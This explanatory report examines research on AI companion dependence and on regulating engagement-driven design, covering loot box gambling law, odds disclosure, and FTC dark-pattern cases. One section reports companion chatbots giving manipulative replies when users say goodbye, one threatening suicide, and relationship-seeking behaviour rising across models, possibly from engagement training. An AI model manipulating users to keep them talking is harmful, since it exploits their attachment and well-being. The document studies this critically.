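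Evidence on periods beyond a month comes mainly from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom 439 answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with others. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who dropped out, but no adjustment can fully recover their missing answers. Losing friends might also have caused both the lower well-being and the heavier reliance on a companion. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes other research that also found early comfort followed by decline.

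A randomized experiment would be better evidence that companions displace people, and Chen and Hiniker cite one. Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that, for some groups, a relationship with a companion takes time and energy away from human relationships. This fits the survey and makes harm to some users more likely than the four-week trials alone suggest, but it is still unproven that prolonged use harms the average user. A direct test would vary use at random, for example by setting a daily limit for half of a group of heavy users and comparing the two halves' well-being some months later.

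### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. The most common type was absorption in role-play, with 125 entries, while 86 described attachment to a companion and 13 described compulsive searching for information. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation, 32% conflict with work, study or other activities, and 23% failed attempts to cut down. One user kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and wrote that only chatting relieved the stress of being without it.

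*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study. It used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions with companions from 248,830 Reddit posts and to infer signs of addiction from the text. The most common sign was "mood modification", which here means using the companion to manage one's emotions. On its own this is a poor sign of addiction, since people also phone their friends to feel better. The posts mentioned slightly more benefits than harms (11,245 against 10,852).

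Samples like these can't show how common addiction is. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only the entries in which people described being addicted, so every entry in their sample reports it. Agarwal and colleagues included only popular posts from the Character.AI forum, which may favour dramatic stories. Neither study could diagnose users, follow them over time or determine whether a chatbot caused someone's difficulties or offered an escape from them. The studies do establish that some people experience their use as compulsive and say it damages their lives.

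Critics cited by Shen and colleagues argue that there is too little evidence of real impairment to justify the term "chatbot addiction". Shen and colleagues reply that the accounts they studied include examples of such impairment, and that failing to diagnose a real problem also does harm. For comparison, the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite negative consequences, typically over twelve months. A Reddit post can describe all three, but it rarely includes enough detail for a clinician to confirm them.

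The trials give further reasons for caution. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot and fell with a very warm one, whereas larger doses of an addictive drug typically deepen dependence. They think their results may be better described as the chatbot displacing healthier activities than as addiction. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, then checked four weeks later who had carried on. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the study had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming. However, people assigned a companion may get less attached to it than people who go looking for one.

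"Addiction" may well describe some of the people on Reddit, but it is too strong a word for companion use in general. "Dependence" better fits the growing attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured. Whether "addictive design" should be a legal category is a separate question, because a legislature can restrict a feature without diagnosing the people who use it.

### What makes a companion cling

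Companions' messages don't show on their own whether the clinging is deliberate, but many researchers write as if it were. Chen and Hiniker say that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", and De Freitas and colleagues say that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, though both groups saw only what the companions wrote. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that they don't know whether training, developers' instructions or some side effect of fine-tuning produces the manipulative replies, or whether the designers know how common those replies are.

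There are good reasons to suspect training. In Chai's experiments, choosing replies that were likely to keep users talking lengthened conversations. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest how a developer could end up with a clingy chatbot even without rewarding continued use. Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, and relationship-seeking replies appeal most in the first one. In a comparison of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on ratings could explain this rise, but developers may also have made their chatbots warmer on purpose.

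The farewell study fits poorly with the idea that training for engagement explains the differences between apps. Chai is the only company in the study known to have trained a reward model to keep conversations going, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five that used them. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, and the researchers tested it through a programming interface that may not select replies as the app does. Even with these caveats, the ranking doesn't support the explanation.

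Some clinging does not come from training for engagement. When users try to delete a Character.AI account, a pop-up warns them that they will lose "the love that we shared", according to Shen and colleagues. A designer can add such a sentence to an interface without changing the model. A user of the platform had created the companion that threatened suicide, and it was playing a character from a book who had a mental illness. Language models' training data presumably also includes many novels in which lovers beg each other to stay, and the models may imitate them when asked to play a lover.

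There is good evidence that a training objective can prolong conversations, but very little that it causes the manipulative replies people get when they say goodbye. A company could test this fairly easily by sending the same few hundred goodbyes to a model before and after training it for engagement, keeping the characters and instructions the same, and counting the manipulative replies. Outside researchers can't run this test on a commercial companion because they can reach only the released version.

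## Loot boxes treated as gambling

Regulators in several countries have tried to apply gambling laws written with casinos and lotteries in mind to loot boxes. Under most such laws, a court has to find that the player stakes something, that chance decides the result, and that the player can win something of value. Outcomes have depended largely on how those laws define a game or a prize. A court can apply a gambling law without deciding whether a product harms its users or why its maker designed it as it did, which are hard questions to settle for AI companions.

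### The three elements in one loot box

In Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike 2, players receive locked cases and can buy a key to open one for $2.49. Each case contains one "skin", a decorative weapon finish that gives no advantage in play. According to National Law Review's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes as Illegal Gambling* (2026), the chance of getting the rarest kind of item from one of these cases is about 0.26%, and nearly everyone gets a common item worth pennies. At those odds, a player would need to open about 385 cases on average, and spend about $958, to get one of the rarest items. 37% of players who spent that much would still not have one.

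The stake and the chance are easy to identify here, but the prize is harder. Valve runs a market where players sell skins to each other for store credit, and other websites trade them for cash. If Valve instead locked every skin to the account that received it, the key would cost the same and the odds would not change, but the player would have nothing to sell. On the reading common among American games lawyers, there would then arguably be no prize, and so no gambling. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes* sets out this reading but warns that it isn't settled law.

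Several American courts have reasoned similarly. In *Mai v. Supercell* (2023), a federal court in California dismissed a suit over the loot boxes in Clash Royale and Brawl Stars. The developer's terms prohibited players from selling their items, so the court found that the items had no measurable monetary value, even though unofficial sites traded them. It also found that the players had suffered no economic injury, because they had paid for a box with a random item and received one. Winston & Strawn's *Loot Box Update* (2022) reports that another judge there had ended a loot box suit a year earlier, while conceding that loot boxes are in one sense a gamble because players pay before they can see the contents.

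Yet a player's excitement hardly depends on the right to resell. When someone opens a Counter-Strike case, a wheel of prizes spins and may stop beside the rare item. Slot machines use the same effect, known as a near miss. According to the complaint described in Courthouse News Service's *New York accuses gaming giant Valve of getting kids hooked on gambling* (2026), the wheel is only an animation, and a random number generator on Valve's server picks the item after the player clicks. Locking the skins to accounts would leave the wheel, the near misses and the variable reward unchanged, but it could take the product outside gambling law.

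The law professor Sheldon Evans has proposed widening the legal definition of value to include an item's worth to players, as well as its price. Chen (2024), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that gambling law would still miss much of the harm, because a game could remove the chance from each purchase and keep players uncertain about later ones. Valve already does something like this in Germany, where gambling rules led it to add an item that shows players what is in a case before they open it, but not what the next case will contain.

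### Spending on loot boxes and problem gambling

The case for treating loot boxes as gambling rests partly on the repeated finding that people who spend more on loot boxes tend to score higher on problem gambling questionnaires. These include questions such as whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose. Garea, Drummond and colleagues pooled the studies in a 2021 meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spicer and colleagues found 0.27 a year later. The link is reliable but modest. Squaring 0.26 gives about 0.07, so loot box spending accounts statistically for roughly 7% of the variation in problem gambling scores.

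The correlation doesn't show which comes first. Loot boxes might accustom players to gambling, people with gambling problems might be drawn to loot boxes, or impulsive people might spend too much on both. Brooks and Clark tested the order of events by following young adults for six months. Among those who did not gamble at the start, people who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling by the end. Spending on game items with no random element did not predict this. This makes it less likely that a general tendency to spend freely explains the link, but an existing taste for chance could still lead someone first to loot boxes and then to betting.

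The direction of causation may matter less to a regulator than to a psychologist. If loot boxes lead people into gambling, restricting them could prevent new gambling problems. If people who already have gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes, some of the publishers' revenue comes from them, and a restriction could protect their money even if it didn't reduce their other gambling.

### Belgium's ban

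In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator, the Belgian Gaming Commission, concluded that paid loot boxes were games of chance under existing law and that companies had to remove them. It threatened to have companies prosecuted if they sold loot boxes without a licence. No company could obtain one, as Queen Mary University of London's *Study claims country-wide loot box ban isn’t practically achievable* explains, so the opinion amounted to a ban. The Commission has confirmed that even simulated casino games that pay out no money are gambling in Belgium, so resale value wasn't the obstacle there that it has been in America.

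Nintendo, Electronic Arts, Valve and Psyonix complied and stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. In *Breaking Ban* (2023), Xiao examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium to find out what other companies had done. Xiao collected the data between April and July 2022, about four years after the Commission's announcement. Xiao had preregistered the hypothesis that none of the games would sell loot boxes, but 82 did. Among games rated suitable for players aged 12 and over, 80.2% sold them.

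The exact figure depends on what counts as a loot box. Karhulahti (2022), in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, recommended the study for publication but questioned some of its classifications. In Wild Rift, for example, players seemed to have to buy a pass and then keep playing to earn what opens the boxes, and it is debatable whether that is selling a loot box. Xiao also counted simulated casino games, which earlier surveys in other countries had not, so the Belgian figure isn't comparable with theirs. But only 15 of the 100 games were simulated casino games, and if none of them counted, at least 67 games would still have been selling loot boxes.

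Karhulahti also doubted that a single survey could show that the ban was ineffective. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who don't, and helmet use has risen from 35% to 60%, though the law may not be the cause. A ban on loot boxes might also work slowly. And Xiao counted games, not players or money, so the survey can't show how much Belgians' spending fell when the large companies withdrew. These are fair objections to calling the ban useless, but most of the top-earning games still contained loot boxes after four years, so the ban was plainly not being enforced.

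Xiao argues that such a ban can even do harm, because parents think their children are safe and because games that break the rule replace games whose makers obeyed it. The first worry is plausible, but the second needs more evidence because, as one of the study's reviewers pointed out, if Nintendo withdraws three games, every game below them moves up the ranking even if it gains no players.

Blocking by location was also unreliable. G.o.P. 3 seemed to hide its loot boxes from Belgian internet addresses, but players could get round this with a service that disguised their location, and the block failed at Brussels airport even without one. Xiao therefore recommends against blanket bans. The survey itself supports a narrower conclusion, that someone has to check whether games comply with a ban. Anyone with an iPhone in Belgium could have found most of these loot boxes, but it took an academic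 study to count them. According to Xiao's own summary, *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (2023), Belgium's justice minister accepted the results when journalists asked about them in August 2022. A ban on a training objective would be harder to check, because an inspector couldn't find the breach by opening the app.

### The Dutch case against Electronic Arts

The Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, also began in 2018, with a study of ten games. It found that four broke the law because chance determined what was in their loot boxes and players could trade the contents outside the game. Trading gave the contents a market value, so they counted as a prize under the ordinary test for gambling. Three of the publishers agreed to change their games, but Electronic Arts refused.

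The dispute concerned FIFA, the company's football series. In its most popular mode, Ultimate Team, players assemble a squad of footballers and play matches with it. They get new footballers from packs, which they buy or earn by playing, and a pack may contain a star or no useful footballers. In 2019 the regulator ordered Electronic Arts to remove the packs or pay €250,000 a week. Clifford Chance's *The Ultimate Loot Drop* (2022) puts the maximum penalty at €5 million, while PC Gamer's *Electronic Arts gets $11M loot box fine overturned* gives a total of €10 million, perhaps because the order covered two Electronic Arts companies.

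The District Court of The Hague upheld the order in 2020. Players could open packs without playing a match, so the court treated the packs as a separate game of pure chance. On 9 March 2022 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, disagreed and cancelled the penalty. It accepted that packs add an element of chance, but reasoned that people open them in the same mode in which they use the footballers, and that opening a pack at a separate moment "does not make it a separate game" (translation from Gamepressure's *Lootboxes in FUT are Not Gambling in the Netherlands; EA's Appeal Succeeds*). The court therefore assessed Ultimate Team as a whole, which it considered mainly a game of skill.

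Mein-MMO's *FIFA 22* reports two further reasons: players earned most packs through play, and the black market dealt mainly in whole accounts rather than single packs or footballers. Both concern the typical player. A regulator would presumably worry most about someone who buys hundreds of packs and rarely plays a match, and the fact that most packs are free does not protect that person.

According to Bird & Bird's *FIFA 22 loot boxes no longer regarded as gambling in the Netherlands*, the ruling ended the regulator's practice of automatically treating loot boxes as gambling and set out steps for assessing each one, but it didn't legalise them all. The first step favours publishers, because a company can defend a random draw that would be illegal on its own by building it into a game of skill. The more thoroughly it does so, the stronger its defence. The subtitle of *Paid Video Game Loot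 Boxes Are Not Gambling*, a paper on the case, includes the phrase "shifting the goalpost", which seems apt because the regulator had argued about the value of the prize and lost on the definition of a game. By September 2022 the Netherlands was planning to ban loot boxes outright.

### The 2026 suits in New York and Washington

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve on 25 February 2026, calling its loot boxes "quintessential gambling", as Reuters' *New York sues video game developer Valve* (2026) reports. The suit covers Counter-Strike, Dota and Team Fortress. Earlier American plaintiffs had lost largely because the developer's terms prohibited resale, and James's case depends on Valve having allowed resale. Valve runs the official market and takes a commission on its sales. The complaint also says that Valve knowingly tolerated, and at times supported, outside sites where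 players sell skins for cash, even though its own terms forbade such sales. One skin has sold for more than $1 million.

Valve asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. It argues that players stake nothing because they always get what they paid for, one skin per box. It also argues that skins are not "something of value" under New York's statute because they are not money, property, or tokens that players can exchange for either. PC Gamer's *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit* reports that the company's lawyers compare the boxes to packs of baseball cards, which also contain random items that people resell, in one case for $5.2 million. The comparison is a good one, and it exposes a weakness in a test based on resale. But no American court has ruled on whether card packs are gambling. Courts dismissed the suits against card makers because the buyers couldn't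 show a loss.

If James wins, Valve might have to stop selling loot boxes in New York and pay three times its profits from them. Other publishers could probably avoid the same result by locking items to accounts. James's complaint describes at length the near misses and the risk to teenagers, but its gambling claim depends on players being able to turn a skin into money.

Washington's suit, which state attorney general Nick Brown filed on 3 February 2026, does cover rewards that nobody can cash out, but it is about casino apps, not loot boxes. The main defendants, Playtika and Aristocrat, run 16 apps in which people buy virtual chips and bet them on slots, poker and similar games. Winners receive more chips, which they can use only to keep playing. The attorney general's office says the apps have taken more than $225 million from residents since September 2020, and that some individuals have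 lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Brown relies on *Kater v. Churchill Downs*, a 2018 decision in which a federal appeals court held that virtual casino chips were a "thing of value" under Washington law, partly because they let people play for longer. On this view, the prize can be more use of the product. That makes the gambling test more relevant to products built to prolong use, although someone talking to an AI companion does not normally stake anything on a random result. The decision may not help much against ordinary loot boxes either, because a skin locked to an account, unlike a chip, can't be bet to keep playing.

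The casino app defendants responded to the 2018 ruling and a $155 million settlement in 2020 by adding free gifts to their games, but it is undecided whether the gifts take the games outside gambling law, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Roll the Dice on Gaming*. Valve also faces private suits in Washington, and a federal judge in Seattle merged three of them in April 2026. The suits could produce a ruling on actual loot boxes under the state's broader idea of value, if the players first show that they lost something.

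### Brazil's ban for minors

Brazil avoided the argument about prizes by writing a new rule into a child protection law of September 2025, often called the Digital ECA. The law, which took effect in March 2026, prohibits loot boxes in video games aimed at children and adolescents or likely to be played by them. It counts something as a loot box if the player pays for random virtual items or advantages without knowing beforehand what they will be. Nobody has to prove that an item has a market price or that opening the box is a separate game, so the defences used by Supercell and Electronic Arts would not work. The European Union is also considering a ban for minors.

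A rule this specific covers loot boxes but would not cover another design with the same pull, such as a daily reward that players lose if they miss a day. It also depends on a game's expected audience, so a publisher may prefer to raise the age rating rather than remove the loot boxes. Whether that protects anyone under 18 depends on how well the publisher checks ages.

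## Publishing the odds of loot boxes

A government can leave loot boxes on sale and require publishers to state the odds. The rule applies whether or not the contents count as a prize under gambling law, so nobody has to decide what a skin is worth. It also costs publishers little. Ball, Lenzner and colleagues write in *Mechanics Under Attack* that some companies began disclosing odds to reduce their legal risk when loot boxes first came under scrutiny as possible gambling.

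### What a 1% chance costs

Suppose a loot box costs $2.50 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants. The chance of missing it n times in a row is 0.99^n, so the chance of having it after n boxes is

P(n) = 1 − 0.99^n.

| Chance of having the item | Boxes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | $172.50 |
| 63% | 100 | $250 |
| 90% | 230 | $575 |
| 99% | 459 | $1,147.50 |

Disclosure rules generally require a game to publish the chance of getting an item from one box, but leave players to work out their chance over many boxes. If the published chance is 1%, some players may wrongly assume that buying 100 boxes guarantees the item.

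Many games guarantee the item after a set number of failed attempts, a feature players call a pity system or pity timer. According to *Gacha Game* (2022), it began with Granblue Fantasy in 2016. If the game in the example guarantees the item in the 90th box, nobody pays more than $225 for it, and the average cost falls from $250 to about $149. Players still have to open 69 boxes for an even chance of getting the item, and about 41% of those who keep buying until they get it will need the 90th box.

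The guarantee also changes the decision to continue. After 80 failures at constant odds, ten more boxes, costing $25, give a 9.6% chance of the item, just as the first ten did. With the guarantee, those ten boxes make the item certain, so a player who has spent $200 has a good reason to go on. In *Gaming the system*, Xiao, Henderson and colleagues (2021) point out that a guarantee makes the gambler's fallacy true within the game, because a run of losses brings a win closer. They worry that players may carry this belief into real gambling, though they had no evidence of this. In any case, a published chance of 1% is incomplete without the terms of the guarantee.

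### How many games publish their odds

Since May 2017, Chinese law has required games to disclose the odds of their loot boxes. South Korea relied on an industry code from 2017 until its law took effect on 22 March 2024. The British government asked the industry to regulate itself, and the principles written by the trade body Ukie took full effect on 18 July 2024. Since December 2017, Apple has required every game in its App Store worldwide to disclose loot box odds.

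Researchers checked compliance in the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in each country. Xiao, who surveyed Belgium's ban, co-wrote all of these studies, including *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023), *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) and *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025). The percentages below are shares of the games found to sell loot boxes. Odds are "prominent" if they appear automatically on the purchase page or behind a button that mentions probabilities.

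| Country and year | Rule | Odds for at least one loot box | Prominent odds in the game | Odds shown automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | Law | 95.6% | 12.1% | 5.5% |
| South Korea, 2024 | Law | 84.4% | 34.4% | 2.2% |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | App store rule | 64.0% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| United Kingdom, late 2024 | Industry code and app store rule | 63.0% | 12.3% | 2.5% |

China's disclosure rate includes 35 games that published odds only on their websites, while South Korea's counts only odds that players could find from the purchase page. Xiao and Park treat the two rates as directly comparable, but on roughly the South Korean standard, China's would be 57%. The South Korean survey took place within weeks of the law taking effect, so compliance may have improved since.

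The British code had little effect. It requires games to give odds for every loot box, but only 8.6% did so for all the loot boxes Xiao and Lund could find in an hour of play. In June 2024, they had sent Ukie and the government a list of games that broke the rules, with screenshots. When they checked again after the code took effect, none of the 70 games that had lacked odds and still sold loot boxes had fully complied, and all were still in the App Store. Compliance with Apple's rule was also low in the Netherlands, where 34.9% of games disclosed odds in mid-2024 (48.4% excluding simulated casino games).

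South Korea's earlier industry code had a similar weakness. The self-regulator reported compliance above 90% and published a monthly list of offenders, but Valve's Dota 2 stayed on that list for more than five years.

### Where companies put the odds

China's law let companies publish the odds either in the game or on its website, and set no format. Most of the websites put the odds among news posts, where later announcements pushed them down the page. One game showed its odds only to players who opened a chat with a customer support bot and typed "probabilities" in English, although the game was in Chinese.

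South Korea's law is much more specific. Companies must give the odds on the purchase screen, or link to them from there if space is short, and any web page used to give the odds must be text-searchable. They must also state the terms of any guarantee. This specificity probably helps explain why prominent odds were almost three times as common in South Korea as in China. But a button marked "probability information" in EA Sports FC Mobile led to an error page, and players of a baseball game were told to leave the purchase screen and look through the account settings. Of the 47 games that mentioned a guarantee, only 12 gave all the required details.

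The Korean law also requires games to publish separate odds for each item, and 71% of the games that disclosed odds did so. Odds for a whole category can be badly misleading. If a "legendary" category has a 1% chance and contains twenty equally likely items, the chance of getting a particular one is 0.05%. A player would have to open 1,386 boxes, for $3,465 at the price above, to have an even chance of getting it. The items may also not be equally likely, in which case some would be even harder to get.

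### False odds and enforcement

Even prominent, detailed odds can be false. In January 2024 South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the games company Nexon ₩11.6 billion (about $8.9 million) for deliberately misstating odds in MapleStory. The evidence included internal company documents. Shin & Kim's *South Korea is Expected to Tighten its Loot Box Probability Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes another Korean developer that sold loot boxes for about five years without telling players that they had no chance of getting one item until they had used a certain number of boxes. The company called this an honest mistake, but the commission still fined it because the consumer law does not require proof of intent or negligence.

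A separate body, the Game Rating and Administration Committee, enforces the 2024 disclosure law. It regularly checks the most popular games, rechecks them when they add loot boxes, and investigates complaints, almost half of which allege manipulated odds. In the first 100 days it examined 1,255 cases and requested 266 corrections, of which companies made 185. Formal orders followed in five cases, all involving overseas companies, none of which had complied by early July 2024. The maximum fine for ignoring an order was only about $14,500, although the law also allows up to two years in prison.

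South Korea has since strengthened enforcement. Shin & Kim report that companies have faced punitive damages since August 2025, and that overseas companies have needed a domestic agent since that October. A major Korean company recently announced full refunds after showing players odds of "X or less" for items that it had set internally to "less than X", which made the best advertised odds impossible to get.

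### Whether players use the odds

*Gaming the system* shows where Chinese companies published the odds, but not whether anyone read them. *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* reports a survey of 879 people in China, 428 of whom had bought loot boxes in the past year. About 85% of these buyers had seen published odds. Among them, 168 had seen the odds only on the purchase page and 37 only on a website, although more of the games in *Gaming the system* published them on a website than on the purchase page.

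Of the buyers who had seen odds, 72% said the odds had made no difference to their purchases, 19% said they bought fewer loot boxes and 8% said they bought more. People may misjudge what affects their spending, and purchase records would be better evidence, but these answers don't suggest a large effect. Players who know the odds of one box also can't tell from them how much they will need to spend to stay competitive as the publisher adds new prizes.

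Xiao and Park found no published research on whether players understand loot box odds, but an experiment with abstract lotteries gives some idea of how people use such figures. In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) paired 401 sellers with 401 buyers online. One lottery had an 80% chance of nothing, a 19% chance of 10 coins and a 1% chance of a 120-coin jackpot, and was worth 3.1 coins on average. Depending on their group, sellers could merge the odds of the two prizes into a 20% chance of "either 10 coins or 120 coins", show the five best results from 400 draws, or do both. Sellers who had both options used at least one 91% of the time.

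| What buyers saw | Most they would pay, on average (coins) | Jackpots they expected in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Full odds | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| Full odds and the best results | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| Merged odds | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| Merged odds and the best results | 23.1 | 21.2 |

The lotteries in the experiment always had one jackpot. Buyers who saw full odds were willing to pay over a third less than buyers who saw merged odds, which supports South Korea's requirement that publishers disclose the odds for each item. But they would still pay about three times what the lotteries were worth. A publisher that discloses every probability can also raise players' expectations by announcing other players' wins, as Clash Royale does in its clan chat. The buyers were bidding for coins, so the experiment doesn't capture any pleasure players get from opening a box or owning a rare item. The comparison is also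 not fully randomized, because sellers chose what buyers saw.

### The Genshin Impact settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Cognosphere, the publisher of the free-to-play game Genshin Impact, of deception even though players who looked for the loot box odds could find them. The FTC announced a $20 million settlement with the company, which does business as HoYoverse, in January 2025. The complaint covered children's privacy as well as loot boxes.

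HoYoverse promoted the game's most desirable prizes, "five-star" heroes, one at a time in short events. Each box typically had a 0.3% chance of containing the featured hero and the same chance of containing a different five-star hero. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, describes how a player could find these odds. HoYoverse advertised a "massive drop-rate boost", with a "Details" button that led to a picture of the hero and the words "Percentage of 5-Star Item Drops: 50%". A second "Details" button led to the base probability of 0.6% for a five-star hero. Players had to read the next paragraph, which some had to scroll down to see, to learn that the first five-star hero they won had a 50% chance of being the featured one.

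The 50% was accurate as a share of five-star wins, but players could easily mistake it for the chance per box. A player would need only one box for an even chance of getting the hero if the odds were 50% per box, but needs 231 at 0.3%. Those 231 boxes cost about $560 to $620 at the game's prices, ignoring any guarantee.

The prices were also hard to see. Players bought Genesis Crystals with real money, exchanged them for Primogems, and then exchanged 160 Primogems for a token that opened one box. Each box cost between $2.42 and $2.67, depending on how many crystals the player bought at once. The FTC alleged that these layers of currency misled players about how much they were spending and how much a prize was likely to cost, and were unfair to children and teenagers.

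All five commissioners voted to refer the case, but Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from the counts on virtual currency and on marketing loot boxes to children. Ferguson compared the currency arithmetic to working out which jar of peanut butter is cheaper, and argued that parents could prevent large bills by withholding their credit cards. The arithmetic is simple, but its difficulty may not be the main problem. Some experimental evidence suggests that people will pay more for a gamble priced in tokens than in pounds, even when one token equals one pound, and that awkward exchange rates make no clear difference. On marketing to children, Ferguson left open the possibility that virtual slot machines could be illegal, but found that the FTC had not assembled strong evidence of injury.

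The settlement required HoYoverse to disclose its odds and exchange rates, stop misrepresenting odds and prices, and offer loot boxes directly for real money as well as for virtual currency. It also barred the company from selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. HoYoverse called many of the allegations inaccurate, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Hoyoverse agrees to $20 million settlement with FTC over loot boxes*. Because the company settled, no court decided whether layered currencies are deceptive or unfair. The settlement also set no minimum odds.

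### When disclosure works

There is little evidence that publishing odds reduces spending much. At most, disclosure has given players accurate odds where they will see them, and South Korea has come closest to this, partly because its law requires a number that outsiders can check. If the stated chance of a prize is 1%, players who pool their results from 10,000 boxes should find about 100 prizes, and finding only 50 would be almost impossible by luck. Hearthstone players discovered an undisclosed guarantee by analysing their purchases in this way. If a companion developer merely promises not to train for engagement, users have no such number to test.

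A fixed place and format make the odds easier to find and the rule easier to enforce. An inspector can quickly check whether the purchase screen shows the odds, but may have to search a whole website to establish that they are missing from it. South Korea could go further and require the odds to appear automatically in a standard box, like the nutrition labels on the front of food packets.

Players' own checks are much less useful for very rare prizes. At a stated chance of 0.01%, 10,000 boxes should yield one prize on average, so finding none wouldn't show that the published odds are false. For odds that low, a regulator has to compare the published figures with the settings on the company's servers.

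## Dark patterns and addictive feeds before regulators and courts

Gambling laws and odds rules apply to purchases that depend on chance. Consumer protection law is broader, and regulators have used it against checkout pages, cancellation forms and video feeds. They have to show that a design misled or injured people, or that a company neglected a risk. Injured users can also sue. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held two social media companies liable for harming a young woman through the design of their products.

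### The American tests for deception and unfairness

American law bans "unfair or deceptive" practices without listing them, so the FTC has published statements on how it interprets each term. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. If a seller aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges reasonableness from that group's perspective, so an advertisement for children has to be clear to a reasonable child. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to mislead.

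The FTC can find a practice unfair even if it misleads nobody. It requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In the 1970s, the agency used unfairness more loosely, against practices it considered contrary to public policy, which alarmed Congress. The FTC adopted the current test in 1980, and Congress wrote it into law in 1994. But according to the FTC's history of the doctrine, the agency almost entirely avoided using it for the rest of the 1990s.

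The injury is usually a loss of money or a risk to health. Small losses count if enough people suffer them. A design that costs two million people $10 each does $20 million of damage. But under the 1980 statement, emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. This seriously limits the test's use against AI companions, whose best-documented effects are attachment, sadness when a conversation ends and a slightly delayed goodbye.

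### Epic Games and the accidental purchase

Epic Games publishes Fortnite, a free game that earns money by selling costumes and other virtual items. In December 2022 the company agreed to pay $520 million to settle two FTC cases. Of this, $275 million was a penalty for violating children's privacy law, and $245 million was for refunds to players whom the FTC said Epic had charged for things they did not want.

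Fortnite let players buy items with a single button press, and the FTC alleged that the button layout was confusing and inconsistent. Players bought items while trying to preview them, while the game was loading, or while waking it from sleep mode. Until 2018, children could buy the game's currency with a stored credit card without a parent's approval. When customers disputed charges with their card companies, Epic locked their accounts, and they lost access to everything else they had paid for.

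The FTC based the refund case on unfairness, and the facts fit the test closely. The charges to millions of players added up to a large sum. Players could hardly avoid charges caused by pressing the wrong button, and a confirmation screen would have delayed other players by about a second. Epic had received more than a million complaints, and its employees had repeatedly warned about the problem. The FTC alleged that Epic used internal tests to make the cancel and refund controls harder to find.

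The FTC didn't need a theory of addiction in its case against Epic, because each unwanted purchase left a record of the amount charged. There is no comparable record of harm when someone chooses to open a chatbot and stays up too late talking to it. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for regulating prolonged conversation than for regulating a companion app's confusing sales page.

### Amazon Prime's "Iliad"

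The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its delivery and streaming subscription. The agency alleged that some checkout buttons completed a purchase and also enrolled the customer in Prime without making the enrollment clear. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that customers had to press a button with wording such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping" to decline. Customers who later wanted to cancel faced what the FTC called a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option cancellation process" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

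Much of the FTC's evidence came from Amazon's own files. Employees described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer" and driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world", according to Fortune (2025). Willkie (2025), a law firm's account of the complaint, says internal documents often mentioned "accidental" sign-ups and that employees asked for a fix. Executives allegedly refused because a clearer design would reduce profits.

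Documents like these are valuable because they record a choice between designs. A confusing cancellation page might be the result of carelessness, but not plausibly if the company rejected a clearer page because it knew fewer people would stay subscribed after seeing it. A companion developer that tested a less clingy model and dropped it because retention fell would leave similar evidence, though it would be useful only if somebody could demand to see it.

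Besides the general ban, the FTC relied on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. This law requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a renewing subscription before taking billing details, to get the customer's informed consent, and to provide a simple way to stop the charges. Unlike the general ban, it also lets the FTC seek a penalty for a first violation. Shortly before trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by taking billing details before disclosing all of Prime's terms.

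Amazon settled with the FTC in September 2025 for $2.5 billion. JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* reports that $1.5 billion is for customers and $1 billion is a civil penalty, and that Amazon must simplify cancellation. Subscription Insider's *FTC Clinches $2.5B Settlement with Amazon Over Prime Subscription Practices* notes that the company admitted no wrongdoing. The FTC estimated that the practices had affected 35 million customers, so the $1.5 billion comes to about $43 each, less than a third of the $139 annual price of Prime when the agency sued. One of the Fortune articles argues that Amazon got off easily.

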